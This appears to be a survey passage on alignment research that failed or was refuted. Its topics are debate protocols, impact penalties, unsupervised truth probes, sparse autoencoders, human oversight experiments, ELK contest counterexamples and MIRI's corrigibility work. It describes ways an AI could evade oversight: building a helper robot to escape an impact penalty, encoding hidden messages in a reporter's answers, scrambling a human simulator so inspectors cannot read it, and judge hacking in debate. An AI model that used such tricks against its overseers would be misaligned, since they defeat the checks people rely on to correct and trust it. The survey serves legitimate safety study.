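*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plain account of the 2025 protocol. In the comments on it, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she believed the title was going to be changed. Irving answered, "I agree with this!" The July 2026 revision still has the old title.

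Her reason goes back to the 2020 post, which posed the problem of telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the post's examples because it rejects arguments in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion, which include most proofs. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, wondered whether this was too harsh, since many people had believed that obfuscation could make a lie *win*. The theorem is a real advance on that point if its assumptions hold.

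One commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must be the same or similar models, and that if the prover is much stronger, "we should expect arguments which [the prover] can navigate" in ways its opponent can't answer. Another asked about a judge who makes systematic mistakes, such as finding cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Irving agreed that this could break the scheme, and gave safety research as a worrying case because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

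A stable argument provably exists if every basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it, since the debaters can then take a majority vote. But no one can tell from the judge's answers whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note, works out how badly a shared blind spot would damage the vote.

### Results from 2026

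Chen, Kalai and Xi asked whether the second debater is necessary. In their protocols, a single AI system tries to convince a checker who can consult human judgement only a few times. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that this is impossible for some computations, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the checker has to verify them all. Chen and colleagues therefore considered robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If errors in 10% of the answers cannot change the result, a false result must involve more errors than that, and 44 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 99%. In the 100-step argument, 44 checks find the false step only 44% of the time. Chen and colleagues also handle the case in which the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, where a single check is enough.

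Robustness and stability are similar properties, and the impossibility result concerns the same kind of argument that prover–estimator debate rejects. So whether people can check an argument with little effort seems to depend on how much one mistake can change the conclusion, rather than on whether there is a second debater.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover–estimator debate. Small models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters debated multiple-choice questions about long texts, and stronger commercial models judged them. Training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover's average reward was negative and its behaviour hardly changed. In one debate printed in the paper, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the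 text.

Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by reward can learn. They may be right, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to play the game. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou say they did not test obfuscated arguments. In another research update from July 2026, reinforcement learning on debate games made the proposed answers more accurate but also led to "judge hacking".

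Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since the 2020 post had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and that his team hoped to build more datasets to probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes favours experiments with better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply. She would test whether these judges reach the right answer nearly every time, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

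### What the counterexample needs

The RSA example assumes, as cryptographers do, that nobody can quickly factor the product of two large random primes, so it would fail if someone found a fast factoring method. The logic example assumes only a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. Nobody has proved that the flaws in the physics arguments were hard to find, and better physicists might have found them. Barnes now thinks it plausible that her general recipe doesn't work for every false claim, and that her honest debaters could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

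Every version also assumes that the honest debater has about as much computing power as the liar, since an honest debater with a hundred times more could check all 100 steps. In every version, the conclusion depends on all the steps.

Under these conditions, the broad hope of 2018 is a dead end, because debate between realistic systems can't be relied on to verify every answer that has an argument humans could check, however long. Debate may still work for arguments that a debater can write out in full, and for stable ones. How much that covers is unknown. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate from untranslated texts. Such a model may have learned what a sentence means without having any compact argument that a person could check.

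Pfau has suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters read a textbook proof that the judge doesn't read, then debate whether the book uses a certain theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau doesn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

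## Failures found by running a method

When Guan and Hou's small models failed to learn prover–estimator debate, nobody could tell whether the protocol was at fault or the models were too weak. Failed runs often leave this doubt. The ELK report needed only a description of a bad reporter, and Soares and colleagues needed only some algebra, so a bug or a small budget can't explain their results. A failed run shows that something went wrong in practice, but researchers then have to work out why.

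### Penalties for side effects

A robot that has to cross a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't mention vases. Amodei and colleagues gave this example in 2016. One family of proposals subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

total = task reward − λ × impact.

On Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind called this "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are hard to write down, but "don't change much" may be easier to capture and would at least prevent catastrophes.

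To measure impact, a designer needs a baseline, which is a world to compare the present one with. Krakovna and her colleagues proposed relative reachability, which considers every possible state s of the world:

impact = average over s of max(0, ease of reaching s from the baseline − ease of reaching s from here).

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the measured impact rises. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Alex Turner and colleagues, measures impact with a set of extra goals instead of states. It estimates how well the agent could do at each goal if it switched to pursuing that goal, and penalises any increase or decrease in that ability. An agent under this penalty should avoid gaining power as well as breaking things.

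Researchers tested impact penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. On the short route, the agent pushes the box to a place where nobody can move it again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. According to Filan's 2019 collection, *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, almost every published penalty makes the agent take the longer route.

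Filan collected fourteen situations, so that anyone with a new penalty could check it against them. Some are much harder than the box:

| Situation | Right behaviour | Penalty that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system folds laundry while its owner eats sushi next door | Fold the laundry | One that allows only changes on an approved list, so the system may stop the meal |
| The system has painted a car pink, and the owner is about to notice and post about it | Do nothing more | One that compares the world with how it would be if the system had never acted, so the system may trick the owner into not noticing |
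| The system has built a working nuclear plant but not its safety features | Add the safety features | One that compares each step with doing nothing from now on, so the system may let the radiation out |

A designer can fix the pink car case by comparing each step with doing nothing from now on, but then the nuclear plant case becomes a problem. A penalty can also fail because of how it describes the world. Almost any action eventually moves nearly every molecule in the atmosphere, so a penalty that counts displaced molecules can't distinguish cooling a data centre from starting an ice age.

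Filan warned that he had probably got at least one case wrong. He wrote that, as far as he knew, every published method in its default form failed a case in which the system foresees a drastic request and manipulates its supervisor into asking for something smaller. A reader doubted that this was true of penalties that compare each step with inaction. Filan defended his claim, then decided his defence was wrong.

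### The agent that builds a second agent

None of the fourteen situations involves an agent that builds a helper. Armstrong described such an agent in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, in February 2020. His agent earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. A red button represents one of the extra goals in attainable utility preservation. The agent's ability to achieve that goal is γⁿ, where n is its distance from the red button and γ is the discount factor. The agent starts eight moves away, so if γ is 0.9, its initial ability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

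Suppose the penalty applies to any rise above that starting level of 0.43. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, where the agent's ability would be 0.9 and the penalty about 0.47, so a heavily penalised agent takes a long detour. But parts for a second robot lie beside the agent, so it can assemble them and program the new robot to take the short corridor while the agent stays where it is. The second robot passes next to the red button, but the agent is still eight moves away, so its ability is still 0.43 and it incurs no penalty.

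The trick works only if the first robot gives up control. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the second obeyed, the first could get the red button pressed in one move, and its ability would be 0.9 after all.

A penalty that compares each step with doing nothing is even easier to avoid. The agent programs its helper to stand still for two turns and then act freely. The agent's ability to reach the red button doesn't change during construction, because it could still walk straight there. After that, the agent does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the helper acts.

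To fix this by counting the helper's abilities too, the designer would have to define a helper. Armstrong pointed out that the second "robot" could be a boulder rolling down the corridor, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose differently. The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can pass the red button without becoming able to press it. The general problem is that a penalty on what an agent *could* do rewards it for restricting its own options in convenient ways.

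This counterexample applies only to penalties on gaining ability. Armstrong found that a helper does not let the agent avoid a penalty on *losing* ability, so relative reachability still protects against irreversible damage, though it never prevented the agent from gaining power.

Armstrong found this flaw by reasoning and did not train an agent to demonstrate it. The grid-world tests had not revealed it, and hardly could have, because an agent that can only move and push boxes can't build anything.

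Turner replied within days with a version that penalises the agent for becoming better at its *own* task. A helper is useful to the agent only if it improves the agent's prospects on that task, so he expected the new penalty to rule out such tricks. Other researchers doubted the whole approach. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner quotes Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for him but thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems. A review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that the early results were promising but important challenges remained unsolved.

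Attainable utility preservation is still in use. Nayebi bases his score for avoiding irreversible effects on an extension of it. He assumes that created agents inherit the assistant's values, which rules out Armstrong's free helper.

### A probe that needs no answers

Researchers looking for a practical answer to ELK hoped to read a model's knowledge directly from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. They can train a probe, a small classifier, on these numbers, but that normally takes correct answers, which people lack in exactly the cases that matter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them, called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

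1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, by minimising (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

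The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model besides truth would have this structure.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Putting a series of wrong answers in front of the questions lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to find knowledge in the model even when the model's output was wrong. The research group EleutherAI based its own ELK work on the method.

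### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. In the letter-counting example, the probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss while detecting only whether the number of letters is even.

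The paper's second theorem shows that any CCS probe, even an imperfect one, can be converted into a probe for anything else without changing its loss, if the loss is slightly corrected. The conversion replaces both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever its answer differs from the desired one.

The theorems show that such probes exist, not that training finds them, and a simple probe may be unable to represent most of them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, which the probe should sort into positive and negative, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. Two standard methods that also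 need no labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, failed in the same way.

In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative." The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

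The prompt in the third test described Alice as always giving the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her opinion on the text in question. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

These probes resemble the human simulator in the ELK report, because they report what somebody would say rather than what is true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have this problem too, because a model predicting internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is also roughly consistent. They caution that in the explicit version of the Alice test, the probe may have learned only whether the word in Alice's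 sentence matched the last word of the prompt, rather than what she believes.

Together, the proof and the runs show that nothing in the loss favours truth and that real training sometimes settles on a feature other than truth. A critic could have dismissed the theorem alone because real probes are too simple to count letters, or the banana test alone as bad luck with one model. The original accuracy figures are still correct. Truth was often the most prominent feature in those datasets, and PCA, which ignores consistency, made very similar predictions.

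Several later papers have tried to repair or replace CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation step to remove prominent distractions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks CCS and accepts that any yes-or-no variable should have the consistency CCS looks for. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still interprets the output of CCS as the model's own estimate of truth.

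*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a different method that needs no labels and compares it with CCS. The new method scored 77% against CCS's 67% on maths problems, 91% against 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 68% against 53% on the Alpaca benchmark. The comparison favours CCS, because its figures are for the best layer of the network and the better of its two possible labellings.

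A higher score doesn't show whether a method tracks truth or something that usually goes with it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests several methods, including CCS and PCA, on maths problems with prominent features added, so later methods are now tested on the kind of case where CCS failed. It also tests a probe trained on easy labelled questions, which was the first strategy in the ELK report.

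*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that only 70 of 100 CCS probes trained on Google's Gemma 3 reached 90% accuracy on ordinary factual questions. Even those 70 were affected when the model's representation of facts shifted during a conversation, such as one about consciousness.

The original claim that consistency is enough to identify truth is a dead end. Finding a model's knowledge without labels may still be possible, but a new method now needs some basis for selecting the model's beliefs over Alice's.

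### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each pattern, or latent, corresponds to one concept people can understand, which would let them see which concepts a model is using and perhaps catch it deceiving them. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against.

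Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, therefore looked for a task where SAEs should help and success was easy to measure. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Some requests came with jailbreaks, texts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Other requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the final test had 3,850.

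Their baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations at once. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to do worse on familiar data but better on new jailbreaks, because it had less room to learn coincidences. The opposite happened:

| Detector | Familiar data | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Much worse |
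| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new jailbreaks, so the SAE was apparently losing relevant information.

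The SAEs did help in one way. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training any of the final detectors, so the linear probe benefited too.

Smith and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the failure:

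- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAEs may have learned it badly.
- The SAEs' dictionaries may lack some of the necessary patterns.
- The dictionaries may contain accidental patterns as well as real ones, so a probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The first reason would count against the idea, and the second and third against its execution. If the fourth is right, removing the accidental latents could improve the probes. The team guessed that several were true at once, and was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. In the utility indifference proofs, by contrast, anybody can point to the line of algebra that makes it worth building the mechanical arm that presses the button.

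One negative result would not have changed the DeepMind team's plans, but other groups were getting similar ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) even at spotting flaws in datasets, though they did not rule out uses on other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that they repeatedly found an advantage for SAEs, only for it to disappear when they tried harder to build a strong baseline. Researchers at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The DeepMind team also tried taking the highest value and saw little benefit.

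DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and said that the field had probably over-invested in it. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour, and said it might return to the research if somebody made progress on their main flaws. It planned to turn to other projects, such as comparing models and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a later DeepMind paper called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

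Later work has narrowed down the explanations a little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should recover. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Since the features existed, the SAEs were at fault in this test. This suggests that SAEs can miss concepts in real models too, but it doesn't show that harmful intent is the kind of concept they are designed to find.

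### Helping people to check an AI's answers

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two protocols for this that are much simpler than debate. In both, people know what the AI thinks and that it is usually right.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that clever questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations went with more wrong answers. People may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy helps only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

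In a first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which got 75% of the questions right alone. Participants who only chatted got 69%, and those who also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%. In an extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that the arguments did help when the model was wrong. They also examined 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participants may not have caught the error themselves.

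The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to each answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

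The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Some participants explained that they assumed the AI was right because they had found nothing that contradicted it.

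The way the experiment was run may again be partly to blame. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The first group of recruits scored significantly worse with the list (72%) than without it (74%). The researchers then improved the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared in the second group. They had also designed the experiment to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

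Recchia and colleagues conclude that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They did not test debates with several turns or expert judges. They recommend comparing new protocols with a baseline in which the AI argues for the answer it believes, and they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a protocol had beaten that baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper, is more encouraging about debate. It reports that debates between two AI systems helped judges who already held strong beliefs assess disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

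## What the written record contains and what it leaves out

Recchia and colleagues published an experiment in which their tool didn't help, and Smith and colleagues published the results that made their own team turn away from sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows how many similar results went unpublished. The closest thing to a count comes from the contest for new ELK strategies that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022. People sent their proposals to one place, and ARC wrote down what was wrong with them.

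The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The other 141 proposals won nothing. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, only 30 proposals, from 25 people, came in before 14 January, and these won $70,000.

### What a prize meant

To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already listed. ARC then looked for a new one, and its summary of the results gives at least one for every family of proposals it describes. A prize usually meant that ARC could defeat the proposal only by assuming something worse about the world than it had assumed before, not that ARC expected the proposal to work.

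A proposal defeated by an existing counterexample could receive at most an honourable mention. ARC warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, because existing counterexamples defeated many entries with interesting ideas.

The summary covers nine main strategies and seven smaller ones. Three of the main ones show how the exchanges between builder and breaker went.

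A human simulator has to contain some model of how people think, and several entrants tried to detect it by searching for that model. The developer trains a second network to predict things about people from the reporter's activations, such as how they would answer when unsure, and penalises the reporter if the second network does well. A direct translator should be little help in predicting people, so it should avoid the penalty.

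ARC's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. It gives the same answers as the plain version, but its internal calculations are too tangled for the second network to get anything useful out of them. Cryptographers think it plausible that any program can be scrambled this way, using what they call indistinguishability obfuscation. This would turn two programs that do the same job into versions that nobody can tell apart. Scrambling makes the simulator bigger, but if the direct translator is even bigger, training will still select the simulator.

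A commenter objected that scrambling takes an absurd amount of computation. By one published estimate, scrambling a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years and 20 zettabytes of memory. A judge replied that scrambling multiplies the simulator's size by a constant factor, while the gap between simulator and translator can be as large as the breaker likes. The commenter accepted that this was enough under the rules, but still expected the inspector to win in practice, because training shapes a network's activations so that later parts of the network can use them, and a second network could learn to do the same. The judge agreed that a network can probably learn to read a scrambled reporter, but said the proposals also need the scrambled and plain simulators to be closer to each other than the translator is to the simulator. The case refutes a guarantee but gives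 no reason to think ordinary training produces scrambled simulators.

Other entrants wanted to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. The simplest version rewards answers that vary a lot, because a human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or the camera shows a fake. But a reporter can vary its answers without being honest if it uses the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video.

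The next version rewards answers that are useful as well as varied. The reporter scores well if a second AI system can work out the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. True statements about the vault should help the second system more than random ones.

A reporter can defeat this by using its answers as a code. It can vary the wording without changing the meaning, or choose between yes and no to encode a message whenever people don't know the right answer. Such a code can carry more information than the truth. If the true answer to a question is yes 99% of the time, an honest reply carries about 0.08 bits on average, while a freely chosen reply can carry a full bit.

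ARC thought that a reporter would essentially always have these channels for passing a message, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that the channels defeated. Better entries limited the form of the answers and required them to be consistent with one another. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, are not determined by any other answer. A developer can avoid asking about such irrelevant facts. But if tampering is possible, the video always leaves much undetermined, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter can give whichever answer suits its message. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always work out such a code with little computation, so it treated the claim that it could as a new pessimistic assumption and awarded these entries prizes.

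In the third approach, the developer builds up the predictor in steps, starting with one so simple that honest reporting may be the easiest way to answer questions. She then trains a series of slightly better predictors, with a reporter for each, and penalises the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next rather than the complexity of each reporter. Staying honest should need only a small change each time, while switching to a human simulator means adding a whole model of human reasoning. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a real model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

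A problem arises when the predictor learns a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life example, it might first track moving objects and later add a simulation of the cells, which initially has a tiny weight in the final prediction. The honest reporter still needs a complete translation for the cells immediately, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. Training could then produce a reporter that is honest about some of what the predictor knows and says what people would expect about the rest. This counterexample doesn't apply to a series in which the predictor's concepts change gradually throughout, if such a series exists.

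The other main strategies failed as follows:

| What the developer requires | How it fails |
|---|---|
| The reporter's answers change only slightly when the predictor's activations do | A predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes everything, so honest answers would jump too |
| The reporter reads only a few of the predictor's activations | Sometimes fewer activations are enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
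| The reporter sees a compressed version of the activations, without the details that reveal what people will see | The compressed version can itself consist of the human simulator's guesses |
| The answers stay plausible after the developer alters the predictor so that one answer changes | The reporter treats the alteration as a signal and describes the imagined case as a person would |
| The predictor hands part of its work to a model of human reasoning, using the reporter's description of the world | The reporter describes a fictitious computer, so that the model spends its time on a calculation the predictor wants |

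### Gaps in the best-kept record

ARC estimated that the families in its summary covered about 90% of the entries. That leaves about 20 proposals whose contents and flaws are public only if the entrants published them. ARC said it would not post all the entries but encouraged people to post their own, and some did so in the comments. One linked to a proposal that had won $10,000. Another summarised an honourable mention, which tried to make the reporter unable to model minds, and asked for help checking whether it survived the known counterexamples.

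ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgements and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct, and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. For example, it wasn't sure how to judge entries that let the reporter choose which activations to read. They failed for nearly the same reason as a strategy in the original report, and it was unclear whether a counterexample with "identical structure" counted as an old one. This seldom affected who won a prize, because most of these entries had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample.

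One entrant disputed how ARC had classified a proposal. This was the entrant's fifth submission, which reversed the usual training. Instead of learning to answer questions from the predictor's activations, z, a model learns to generate z from a question Q and its correct answer A. To answer a new question, the developer tries every possible answer and picks the one with the highest value of

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A),

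which is how likely the answer was beforehand times how well it accounts for the activations. A penalty on computation should favour a model that goes straight from "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. The alternative model would first have to work out all the situations in which a person would say "diamond".

The judge who replied had placed the proposal in the family that coded messages defeat. The entrant answered that the model is rewarded only for matching the activations, so it gains nothing by sending a code. After several more rounds, the judge realised that they had been discussing the entrant's second submission and had overlooked the fifth. The judge then agreed that the fifth looked more promising than the proposals in that family, and sketched a different counterexample, in which the model stops trusting the human answer once it has generated signs of hidden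 tampering. The judge said that this was not yet a formal description. The entrant doubted that training would favour such a model, but later withdrew that comment. The counterexample that best fits this proposal is therefore a list of bullet points in a comment thread, and someone who reads only the summary will probably connect the proposal with the wrong counterexample.

### Work that stayed private

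ARC intended to publish, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares worked on utility indifference, decided in 2018 to keep most new results private. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

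MIRI mainly worried that ideas for aligning AI could also help people build more powerful AI, in ways that are hard to foresee. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from some ideas for this reason, and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Soares also doubted that half-formed ideas would help outsiders much. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. The comparison suits ideas that eventually succeed, because somebody will want to write those up properly, but the people who worked on a failed idea may be the only ones who can explain why it failed.

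Soares also listed the downsides of withholding results. MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and raise money, and lose the chance to speed up other people's work, though this last loss didn't worry him much. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely others were to spend time rediscovering it.

Part of the private work was a search for new foundations for optimisation, designed to be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main focus, and Soares was unsure whether the implementation was to blame. Someone with a similar idea can learn that two well-informed people gave up, but not which designs they tried or why those designs failed. In 2018 Soares had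 also mentioned a solution to the original tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and said a paper would follow soon, or at least eventually. Successors were also the hardest part of the shutdown problem, so a solution could matter a good deal to people working on that problem.

MIRI also held workshops on the shutdown problem, where mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, looked for an agent that would accept a change of goals. According to MIRI's account in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints parts of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "nobody came up with a really good idea". The post retells the failed attempts as a conversation with a computer scientist, whose last suggestion appears only as "[some other clever idea]". MIRI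 objects that this idea gives the agent a reason to frighten its users whenever it suffers a setback, so that setbacks and button presses go together, and then writes "And so on." The 2015 formula has the same flaw, so a reader who knows the 2015 paper can guess what the clever idea was.

The missing attempts matter because MIRI relies on them. An earlier draft of the supplement gave the technical intuitions from this process as the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard. A commenter on the post suggested instead that MIRI's models make the problem "something between hard to reason about and unsolvable" by assuming an ideal utility-maximiser. A list of the workshop ideas, with the reason each one failed, would help decide between these explanations. If all the reasons depended on that assumption, the commenter would have a strong case.

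The work inside AI companies is even less visible. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time staff were adjusting models by optimising their outputs, most of them at the large developers. It listed 18 public outputs for the year under the two headings that cover this work during and after the first stage of training. It also recorded that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda. These figures don't count the methods the companies tried and dropped, but teams that adjust models every day must abandon ideas far more often than they publish papers about them. DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders is an exception.

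### Documents that moved or lost their host

Some published work has become hard to find. Arbital, the website that hosted many of the explanations of utility indifference and its flaws, stopped accepting new accounts and logins, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that LessWrong's team worked with MIRI to copy the public pages to its own site and planned to redirect the old addresses. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* then gathered some of the 2015 to 2017 alignment pages into a reading list. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quoted an Arbital page at length but could not link to it because the site seemed "largely broken".

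Armstrong wrote his 2010 report on utility indifference at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. The institute's reports survived, but it no longer has staff to keep them at a stable address. Shared online documents are even easier to lose, because they stay available only as long as their owners keep sharing them. ARC published its ELK report as a Google document, and the judge in the dispute over the fifth proposal was also reading a Google document, a contest entry. Arb Research's review excludes privately circulated documents, tweets and chat servers.

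### Attempts at an inventory

A few people have tried to collect the failures in one place. The forum post *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* argued that many of the thousands of people thinking about alignment were reinventing ideas that others had already refuted. The author thought a more important group was people who never share their new ideas because they assume somebody must have refuted them already.

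The author offered the example of an AI system that treats people as it would like a more powerful agent to treat it. Within a few replies, the author had realized that the system would need to know what a more powerful agent would think, and that an agent able to work that out would already be as clever as the other one. A reader pointed out that the proposal didn't explain how to give a system this value, or any other. Another suggested a list of standard questions that every proposal must answer before anyone takes it seriously, much like ARC's list of features. Someone else doubted the whole plan, because a list of bad ideas is not a clear explanation of why each one fails. Volunteers from Stampy, a question-and-answer project about AI safety, said they might hold an event for proposals and host a database of the results. Only one reader added a proper entry, on keeping an AI system in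 a "box" where it can affect the world only by talking to a person.

Individual researchers sometimes publish lists of their own failed projects. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, Boris the Brave (2025) announced a write-up of sabbatical projects he had tried and quickly abandoned. He included those that "still have something to say", so even this list is selective.

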